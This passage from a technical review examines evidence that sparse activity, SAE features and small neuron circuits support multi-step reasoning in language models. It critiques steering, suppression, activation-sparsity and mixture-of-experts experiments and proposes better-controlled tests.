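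It is also uncertain how far the theorem applies to actual SAEs. They have many more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so they can learn a separate direction for a combination that recurs often. The SAE of Galichin and colleagues accounted for 84% of the variation in the hidden states with an average of 85 active features, although the missing 16% might matter. Some signals involved in reasoning may not be distributed at all. For example, a feature for "the total so far is 36" could be a single stable direction, which the SAE would keep as easily as it keeps "wait".

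### What a failed feature rules out

Ma and colleagues use strict criteria. A genuine reasoning feature must be active on reasoning text in general, stay inactive on other text with similar wording, and keep its activation on paraphrases of the reasoning. A feature for planning a series of steps would fail, because other activities, such as packing china, can also require planning. Some of the paraphrases also lose content. One that Gemini wrote for the multiplication feature mentions that powers of ten simplify such problems but contains no calculation, so even a feature for calculating in stages should be inactive on it.

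Claim (2) requires only features that contribute to particular steps, not a feature for reasoning in general. In the problem about the rolls, the features for 36 and "subtract 20" would be examples. A search that contrasts reasoning text with ordinary text would probably miss both, because ordinary text also contains numbers and subtractions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that mix cues with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

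Their main tests also concern what activates a feature, while claim (2) is about how changing a feature affects the reasoning. They examined this only in a small steering study, which amplified three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with the same formula and setting as Galichin and colleagues.

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
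| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Only the last feature's change was minimal, though the abstract describes all the changes that way. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Such a strong push might disrupt the model's writing whichever feature it used. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that these features help, but it also doesn't show that they are irrelevant.

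### Suppressing the most active features

If a feature contributes to reasoning, suppressing it should make the reasoning worse. Cheng and colleagues tried this with three of the most active features in the thinking section of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's output. They reduced each feature's strength by 10%, 30%, 50% or 100%, only while the model was writing that section. They report one set of results per feature but don't state which of the four reductions produced it.

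| Change after suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas in LaTeX notation, per 1,000 tokens | −40 | −35 | −30 |
| Answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Share of words that are distinct | −63% | −37% | −42% |
| Phrases like "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34 | −19 | −4 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features, and that the model compensates for the disruption by writing more. But they did not measure accuracy. An answer without a box can still be correct, so the loss of boxes shows that the output was damaged, but not how much of the damage was to the reasoning. The drop in the share of distinct words may be largely due to length, since longer texts repeat more words. If the number of distinct words grew with the square root of the length,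 their share would be 57% lower in a text 5.5 times as long.

They also didn't suppress any random features. Formulas and boxes declined in much the same way for all three features, as expected if removing any strong feature disrupts the model. As in the Pythia experiments, the SAE itself could have caused the decline if the experiment replaced the hidden state with a reconstruction, here from just 20 features per token. The description doesn't make clear whether it did. The opposite effects on phrases like "wait" are harder to attribute to general damage and suggest that the features do affect the style of the thinking section.

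### Choosing components by their effect on the answer

Researchers can avoid cue words by looking for features that are related to correct answers. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones. On GSM8K, always guessing the more common label was right 70.5% of the time. A probe on ordinary SAE features from a step's last token was right 72.4% of the time, and combining the features from the whole step raised this to 74.4%. Their own SAE, which compresses each step into a few features given the preceding text, reached 80.6% in its best version. On MATH-500, the ordinary features did slightly better than the new ones. The new SAE's encoder is itself a language model that they trained to read the steps, so its accuracy shows that correctness can be detected from the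 text, but not that the model that wrote the steps used that information.

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead selects features by their estimated effect on whether the model gets the answer right. The model first writes several solutions, and a verifier scores them. For each feature, the method calculates how a small change in its strength at each token would change the probability of the better solutions relative to the worse ones. It repeats this calculation while scaling the feature from zero up to its actual strength, adds up the results and averages them over a set of problems. The selection therefore depends on the whole solution and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which words signal reasoning.

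They then set the selected features to zero in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and compared the effect on MATH-500 with the effect on AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following.

| Features removed | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 12.1% |
| Random | 59.8% | 9.8% |
| Selected for their effect on correctness | 28.8% | 10.8% |

This is much better evidence for claim (2) than the other experiments on SAE features. Removing the selected features halved accuracy in mathematics, and harmed performance on general instructions less than removing random features did. But the random control is weak unless the random features were as active as the selected ones. The selected features might also help the model write mathematical text of any kind. A test on copying or formatting equations could check this.

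Some of them look very much like cues. One is most active in sentences such as "Let's start with the first step", and another in "Therefore, the answer is 14". Ma and colleagues would presumably have rejected both, yet Li and colleagues selected them for their estimated effect on correctness. A feature can respond to wording and still contribute to the outcome, because a model that writes "first step" may go on to lay out a better solution. A feature that fails the test of Ma and colleagues may therefore still satisfy claim (2).

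Li and colleagues also ran a rough version of the control missing from Galichin and colleagues' steering study. They amplified features chosen by that study's method and, separately, random coordinates of the residual stream.

| Amplified components | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, GPQA | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 24.8% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Random coordinates | 63.2% | 26.8% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
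| Features chosen by reasoning words | 64.0% | 25.8% | 41.8% | 26.8% |
| Features chosen by effect on correctness | 66.0% | 35.4% | 44.0% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues searched over settings for every method and reported the best result, which makes all the methods look better than they are. This probably explains why random coordinates added 4.6 points on GPQA in the Llama model. Galichin and colleagues reported gains of up to four points on the same benchmark in a different model. A gain of that size from a chosen feature is weak evidence that the feature carries the reasoning, unless random choices do clearly worse with the same search over settings.

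### Neurons that hold an intermediate step

The clearest demonstration of claim (2) uses a question that a model answers without writing any steps, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Arora and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by estimating how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens. This selected 257 of roughly 459,000 neurons. They picked 23 with particularly clear descriptions, which fell into six groups, and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4.

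Changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, mostly as their descriptions would suggest. Changing the sixth, for the general idea of a state, had no effect on the top answer. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the group for Texas, which contains only two neurons, the model could still name a state capital, but it named the capital of a different state. General damage would be unlikely to have such a specific effect, and the experiments on R1-Distill showed nothing comparable.

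They also tested one neuron, from a group that seems to make the model name a capital, on 50 questions of this kind. By setting the neuron's strength somewhere between zero and twice its normal value, they could make the model answer most questions with the state instead of its capital. For the Dallas question, that would mean "Texas" instead of "Austin".

The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and used one factor for each group, and the main paper doesn't report the effect of changing random neurons by the same factors. The question requires recalling two facts, which is simpler than most GSM8K problems. Still, the neurons contribute to an identifiable intermediate step, and changing them changes the answer predictably. No similar test has shown this for reasoning features selected by contrastive methods.

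### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether a few directions could make a base model reason like one trained to reason. They compared nine pairs of models, each a base model and a "thinking" model made from it by further training. They first averaged a thinking model's hidden states over each sentence of its reasoning, then trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on these averages. Each feature gave a category of behaviour, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.

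They trained a new steering vector for each category instead of using the SAE's own directions, because a direction that accounts for much of the variation may have little effect on what the model writes. To train the vectors, they ran the base model on the thinking model's text, found where the two models predicted different next tokens, and adjusted the vectors to push the base model towards the thinking model's prediction.

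In the final test, the base model writes the solution while the thinking model runs alongside it. Where they disagree, the small SAE uses the thinking model's hidden state to pick a category. The matching vector is then added to the base model's hidden state, at a strength set by a small network. The table shows MATH-500 results for two thinking models paired with the same base model. One was trained by reinforcement learning and the other by distillation, meaning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

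| Thinking model | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Thinking model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B (distillation) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 8.5% for the four distilled pairs. The paper reports 11% for distillation, which is the average when it includes QwQ-32B, a model that had both kinds of training. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the vectors affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens.

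Two of the reinforcement-learning pairs had controls, tested on GSM8K and MATH-500. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Steering with a randomly chosen category at each point recovered 20% to 28%, and steering with random directions of the same length made the base model do worse than it had without steering. The choice of direction clearly matters. But the thinking model also helps a lot by showing where the base model is about to depart from the thinking model's choice, and that help probably accounts for what random categories recovered.

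Venhoff and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The low recovery for distilled models fits this view, as Galichin and colleagues found that most of their features were absent from the base model. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery could also mean the vectors were harder to train for those pairs.

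For claim (2), it matters that a vector for checking a result makes the base model start a check, while the base model's other components do the arithmetic. The vector can't contain the number 36, because the same vector is used for every problem. Both the Texas neurons and these vectors contribute to the reasoning. The neurons seem to carry part of the content of a calculation, while the vectors influence what kind of step comes next.

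### Why a small circuit leaves claim (3) open

Arora and colleagues call their circuits sparse because few neurons have a large effect on the answer, but representational sparsity is about how many neurons are active, whether or not they affect the answer. A very small circuit can therefore operate within very dense activity. For example, if a third of Llama's neurons were active at the last token of the Dallas question, the 257 in the circuit would make up less than 0.2% of them. The rest might represent the question's grammar, tone or format.

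The usual test of a circuit doesn't make the model's activity sparser either. On a subject-verb agreement task, Arora and colleagues kept about 200 neurons as they were and set the others to their average values. The model's preference for the correct verb hardly changed. But average values are rarely zero, so many of the other neurons stayed active. The test mainly stopped their activity from varying with the sentence.

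The steering experiments have the same limitation. Suppressing the two Texas neurons barely changes the number of active neurons. Venhoff and colleagues improved the base model's accuracy by adding activity along a new direction, but did not measure whether this made the hidden states sparser or denser.

Suppose two models answer the Dallas question with the same 257 neurons, but 5,000 other neurons are active in one model and 150,000 in the other. Suppressing the Texas neurons would change the answer in both models, and the two results would support claim (2) equally well. Only claim (3) predicts that the model with fewer active neurons will make fewer mistakes.

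## What happens to reasoning when sparsity itself is changed?

Testing claim (3) requires making a model's activity sparser or denser and then measuring how well it reasons. Several groups have changed sparsity, mostly to reduce the computation needed to run a model. A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so a computer can skip the arithmetic for it. Because these groups set the level of sparsity themselves, their results are more relevant to claim (3) than a correlation. But they rarely tested multi-step reasoning, and their methods changed other things along with sparsity.

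### Zeroing weak activations in a finished model

The simplest way to change sparsity is to zero some activations without changing the weights. Szatkowski and colleagues did this with their top-p rule, which zeroes the weakest activations, in every feedforward block and for every token. They used the same *p* in every layer and tried many values to find each model's critical sparsity, the largest share of zeros at which the model kept 99% of its accuracy.

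The table gives the critical sparsity of neurons in the Gemma 3 models, averaged over nine tests. The instruction-tuned versions have had further training to follow instructions.

| Parameters | Neurons per layer | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6,912 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| 4 billion | 10,240 | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| 12 billion | 15,360 | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| 27 billion | 21,504 | 74.1% | 84.1% |

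Larger models can do without a larger share of their activity. The trend is less regular in the Qwen2.5 family, where the 3-billion-parameter base model has a critical sparsity of 71.2% and the 7-billion-parameter one has 61.0%. As in inneratom-ai's counts, the number of neurons needed still grows with size, from about 3,400 per layer in the smallest Gemma model to 5,600 in the largest.

A high critical sparsity shows only that the weakest activations contributed little, not that removing them helped, because a model would pass the 99% test whether it improved slightly or lost 0.9% of its accuracy. To support claim (3), accuracy would have to rise as activity fell, and rise more on reasoning than on other tasks. The nine tests couldn't show this, because they mostly consist of short questions about science, everyday situations and trivia, and none requires a worked solution.

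Zeroing weak activations also changes some measures of sparsity much more than others. Suppose a block's activations follow a bell curve centred on zero. The weaker half would account for about 20% of the total absolute value but only 7% of the energy. Setting that half to zero would raise the share of zeros from 0% to 50%, but top-10% energy would rise only from 44% to 47%. Interference also depends on energy, so if each neuron stood for one feature with its own random direction, typical interference would fall by less than 4%. Such a small reduction might not improve reasoning even if interference does limit it, so a model that didn't improve would be weak evidence against the theory.

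### A thinking model with fewer active neurons

In a comparison that involves reasoning more directly, Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed activations in the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. They tested both versions on GSM8K, on a general knowledge test called MMLU-Redux, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They then compared each version's accuracy with its own accuracy at full activity.

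On GSM8K, the Thinking version held up slightly better than the Instruct version. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, moderate sparsity made the Thinking version modestly more accurate than it was with all its activations. Szatkowski and colleagues single out no other improvement, and they see this one as a hint that sparsity could make models more robust. On MMLU-Redux, the Thinking version declined more sharply than the Instruct version, because higher sparsity led it to write longer outputs that hit the length limit.

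The longer outputs make all three results harder to interpret. Zeroing activations changed the text the models wrote, and the text itself affects accuracy. A long chain of thought may help a model recover from small errors, for instance by recomputing 36 − 20, which could explain why the Thinking version held up better on GSM8K. The advantage would then come from the written steps rather than the sparser activity.

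Other results from the same study show no clear division between reasoning tasks and other tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it token by token, critical sparsity was about 81% on a programming test and 63% on graduate-level science questions. It was 83% on questions about everyday physical situations, but only 51% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to.

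The effect also depends on where the zeros are. At the same overall sparsity, *ActTail* (2026) compares zeroing an equal share of activations at every weight matrix with zeroing more at some matrices than at others, depending on a statistical property of their weights. At 70% sparsity, the uneven method gave LLaMA2-7B a 13.5% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, than the even one. At 80%, the uneven method improved the average score on knowledge and reasoning tests by 2.9% in that model and by 8.0% in LLaMA2-13B.

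The effect of a given total sparsity depends on how it is distributed. However, the uneven method's advantage does not directly support Chen and colleagues' idea that an uneven allocation of activity improves reasoning, because they meant unevenness between features, while *ActTail* varies sparsity between weight matrices. The uneven method also outperforms only the even method, which does substantial damage at high sparsity, and not the unmodified model.

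None of this tests whether the sparser hidden states seen on hard problems help a model solve those problems. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* reports that this increase in sparsity occurs almost entirely in the last layer's hidden state. Szatkowski and colleagues instead zeroed activations inside the feedforward blocks throughout the model, which may have left the hidden states as dense as before.

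### Training a model to use fewer neurons

A model that learned to use all its neurons might do badly without some of them even if it could have learned to manage with fewer. Training a model to be sparse from the start avoids this problem. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, added a penalty on feedforward activity to the usual training objective:

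loss = prediction error + λ × average |*h*|

Here *h* is the activation of a neuron, and the average covers all layers, tokens and neurons. The same kind of penalty produces sparse features in an SAE, but here it is applied to the language model itself. The models used ReLU, so the researchers could count the neurons with nonzero outputs.

They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens, using eight settings of λ. They tested them on seven sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. The table shows some of these models along with three variants. Each layer has 5,632 neurons.

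| Training | Active neurons per layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 46.4% |
| ReLU, λ = 0.00002 | 29 | 46.2% |
| The same, with inactive neurons revived | 29 | 46.6% |
| ReLU, larger penalty introduced gradually | 108 | 45.9% |
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 47.1% |

The penalty reduced the number of active neurons by a factor of 31, and accuracy stayed almost the same. For claim (3), this suggests that the number of active neurons has little effect on accuracy in these tests over a very wide range. If sparse activity greatly improved a model's processing, such a large reduction should have had some visible benefit.

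More extreme sparsity lowered accuracy. With λ at 0.00003, average accuracy was 44.8%, about 1.5 points below the model without a penalty, although the paper's main text describes "essentially no drop" up to that setting. At the highest setting, less than one neuron per layer was active on average. The experiment provides little evidence about denser models, because about 84% of the neurons were already inactive without any penalty. The SiLU model has more nonzero values, but many of them may be tiny, and it also has a different activation function.

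At the recommended setting of 0.00002, the penalty left more than 30% of the neurons dead, which Cetin and colleagues define as never active during a training step of about a million tokens. Dead neurons lower the average count of active neurons, but they also reduce the model's capacity. To revive them, the researchers repeatedly moved their input weights partway back towards random starting values. The resulting model still averaged 29 active neurons and scored 0.4 points higher. This difference is small and may be due to chance, but it is larger than the difference in score between the models with 911 and 29 active neurons.

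### Did the penalty affect reasoning?

The seven tests allow only a rough answer. Two of them, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, contain grade-school science questions, and ARC-Challenge was designed so that simple retrieval and word association would fail. At the recommended penalty, ARC-Challenge scores rose in three of the four model sizes, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, while ARC-Easy scores fell in three of the four, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The gains on ARC-Challenge are small enough to be chance, and they shrank from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 2-billion-parameter one, although the overall pattern is what one would expect if sparsity helped with harder thinking.

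Other tests were too hard to reveal an effect in either direction. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, every model scored between 18.6% and 22.3%, about the 20% expected from guessing. All seven tests scored the answer options directly, so the models never wrote any reasoning. None of the tests resembles the problem about the rolls, which has two dependent steps.

The experiment does show how a model allocates activity when activity is penalized. Tokens that come before predictable text, such as parts of web addresses or "doesn", activated the fewest neurons. More informative words, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most, as did the first few tokens of a text. Some tokens activated more than ten times as many neurons as the average. This looks like the strategic allocation that Chen and colleagues describe, but the model uses *more* activity where there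 is more to work out. If the same holds for reasoning, a difficult step would have denser activity than an easy one, even in a model that is very sparse overall.

Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale*, made models sparse by replacing each feedforward block with a set of branching trees. Every token follows one path through each tree, so only the units on those paths are active. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch, perplexity on a general collection of text was 15.8 with ordinary blocks, 16.6 with trees in which roughly 15% of the units were active, and 17.6 with deeper trees in which roughly 5% were. Predictions got somewhat worse as activity became sparser, but the trees also perform less computation per token.

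### The dispute over single-concept neurons

An earlier dispute, from 2023 and 2024, was about a related property, monosemanticity. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, such as French text. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) argued that large models perform well partly because they have fewer such neurons, and that training should discourage them. As evidence, they switched off neurons for French in three Pythia models. This made the smallest model much worse at predicting French text but harmed the largest less, which suggests that the largest relied less on any single neuron.

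To find such neurons during training, they scored each activation *z* by how far it was from the neuron's average:

score = (*z* − average)² / variance

A neuron whose activation usually stays near 0, with a variance of 1, would score 36 when its activation reached 6. The score is high for rare, strong activations, whether or not they have the same meaning. A neuron that responds strongly to both John the Ripper and the Gospel of John could score as high as one that responds only to French. In effect, Wang and colleagues discouraged activity concentrated on a few inputs, which is close to discouraging sparsity.

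The researchers proved that blocking these neurons directly makes the network more monosemantic, the opposite of what they wanted. They instead developed a method that weakens a neuron's response and trains the rest of the network to rely on it less. They reported good results on language, image and physics-simulation tasks. But one of the main language models they used was BERT, an older model that people mostly use to classify text, so its results provide little evidence about step-by-step reasoning.

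Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, pointing out that monosemanticity doesn't consistently decline with model size. By one measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than the larger Pythia-1.4B. They also found that training a model to give answers people prefer made it more monosemantic, mainly in its earlier layers. When they added a penalty on correlations between activations to this training, they reported that the model matched people's preferences better and had sparser activity.

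The evidence for sparser activity was higher variance across activation coordinates. Variance depends on scale, so the result may partly reflect larger activations.

The two groups tested different models on different tasks, so both could be right about their own cases. Neither result settles claim (3). How many concepts a neuron responds to is separate from how many neurons are active, since a model could have 200 single-concept neurons active at once, or only five that each respond to many things. Following human preferences is also a different ability from solving a problem in several steps. The class-selectivity experiment in image networks tests a similar question more carefully.

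### Adding experts

The clearest difference between reasoning and other abilities comes from mixture-of-experts models. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of models with 8 to 256 experts in each layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for each token. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific material and code. They define sparsity as

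sparsity = 1 − active experts / total experts

so a model that uses 2 of 8 experts has a sparsity of 75%, and one that uses 2 of 256 has a sparsity of 99.2%.

Adding experts while keeping the number of active experts fixed steadily improved the models' predictions of their training text. It also improved their scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and its harder variant GSM-Plus, extra experts helped only up to a point, after which performance could get worse. Sparser models still did better on these mathematics problems when the active part of the model was small, but denser models did better when it was large.

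This pattern persisted under two common ways of improving reasoning. In one, the researchers had each model write 128 solutions to every problem and took the most common answer. In the other, they trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems. Both raised accuracy, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. The same reversal appeared in programming when the researchers trained similar models mostly on Python code.

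Taken at face value, this counts against claim (3), since more sparsity helped with knowledge and could hurt reasoning. But adding experts also gives each one less data to learn from. If the 125 billion training tokens are spread evenly, each expert processes about 31 billion in a model that uses 2 of 8 experts, but only about 1 billion in a model that uses 2 of 256. Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematics performance peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for their data. They acknowledge that with more data, the best level of sparsity might be higher, even for reasoning.

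They also produced a similar mismatch without changing sparsity. When they varied the learning rate or the size of the initial weights, some models predicted their training text equally well but performed differently on mathematics. The decline on GSM8K may therefore reflect a general problem with how models learn from limited data, and adding experts is one cause of that problem.

### Why expert sparsity is only a proxy

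In the comparisons with a fixed number of active experts, the researchers raised sparsity by adding inactive experts, which hardly changed the amount of activity. In their models with hidden states of 1,024 numbers, each expert has 2,048 neurons, so with two active experts each token passes through 4,096 neurons. That is 25% of the layer's neurons when there are 8 experts and 0.8% when there are 256, but in both cases their outputs go into a hidden state of the same width.

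Adding inactive experts therefore doesn't directly change the quantities that the argument from interference depends on. Testing that argument would require measuring how many neurons or features are active within the chosen experts, which Nakamura and colleagues did not report. A model can be sparse in its choice of experts but fairly dense within them. Szatkowski and colleagues studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, and found that about as many activations could be zeroed within its experts as in ordinary models. The average share that could be zeroed was very similar across tasks.

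Changing the number of *active* experts does change the amount of activity. Models with more active experts did better at mathematics than models with fewer, even when both predicted their training text equally well. But each extra active expert also adds computation, which could help for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

An earlier study suggests that the width of the hidden state is what matters. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) analysed a small problem in which a model must decide whether two points in a network are joined by a route of exactly two links. In a one-layer transformer, attention must gather the relevant links into a single hidden state before any expert can use them. If the hidden state is too narrow to hold them, adding experts cannot recover the missing links. The researchers proved that the necessary width grows almost in proportion to the number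 of points.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model use up parameters that could have made the model wider. For the same total number of parameters, a model with 64 experts has to be about eight times narrower than one with a single block. Jelassi and colleagues trained both kinds of model and found that mixture-of-experts models matched dense models of the same total size on world knowledge but did worse at mathematics. In the theory, this happens because the hidden states are narrower, and the explanation doesn't depend on how sparse the activity is.

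These studies also differ in which tests they label "reasoning". Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag as a memorisation test, and found that performance on it improves with more experts. Jelassi and colleagues include it among their commonsense reasoning tests, on which mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense ones. The results are compatible because Jelassi and colleagues compared models with the same total number of parameters, whereas Nakamura and colleagues held the active number fixed. But someone relying only on the labels could use HellaSwag as evidence for either side.

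### Sparse weights and small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many components as they could, by fixing them at their average values, without letting the error rise above a target. On average, the circuits left in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 components and 9 connections, and the researchers could explain all of them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers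 Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later looked for short descriptions that reliably predict when a weight matters. They found them for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

The sparse models were easier to understand, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues chose sparse and dense models that performed equally well, so their finding about circuit size can't show that sparsity improves performance.

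A small circuit can also be unreliable. One sparse model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and checking whether the average was high enough. The other tokens in a long list dilute this average, and the researchers correctly predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. Although its method was easier to understand, the sparse model made the same mistake as dense models of similar ability.

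Gao and colleagues limited activations as well as weights in these models, allowing about one activation in four to be nonzero at each component. They also found that activity in the residual stream became more concentrated as the weights became sparser. Any difference between their sparse and dense models could therefore come from the weights, the activations or both. The tasks are also too simple to provide much evidence about reasoning. Even the harder one they traced, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, takes two steps.

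### How close do these experiments come to a test of claim (3)?

No experiment here isolates representational sparsity, and none shows a gain specific to reasoning. Cetin and colleagues come closest to isolating sparsity with their activity penalty, because they kept the architecture, training data and amount of training the same and changed only the penalty's strength, λ. But the penalty affects what a model learns as well as how many neurons it uses, and they didn't test the models on multi-step problems. The mixture-of-experts experiments did test such problems and found a difference between mathematics and knowledge tasks, but the active part of the model stayed the same size while the inactive part grew.

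Zeroing weak activations at run time keeps the weights fixed, which makes the results easier to interpret, but it also removes any information those activations carried. Szatkowski and colleagues could control for this by shuffling the weak activations among the neurons that hold them. If shuffling did more harm than zeroing, and the difference was larger on GSM8K than on trivia, that would suggest that irrelevant activity interferes with reasoning.

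Another test would take little extra work because Cetin and colleagues have already trained the models. These models are probably too weak for GSM8K, but researchers could fine-tune each one on the same simple two-step sums, with and without written steps, and on an equal number of invented facts. If claim (3) is right, models with fewer active neurons should do better on the sums, at least until sparsity is high enough to harm performance generally, but no better on the facts.
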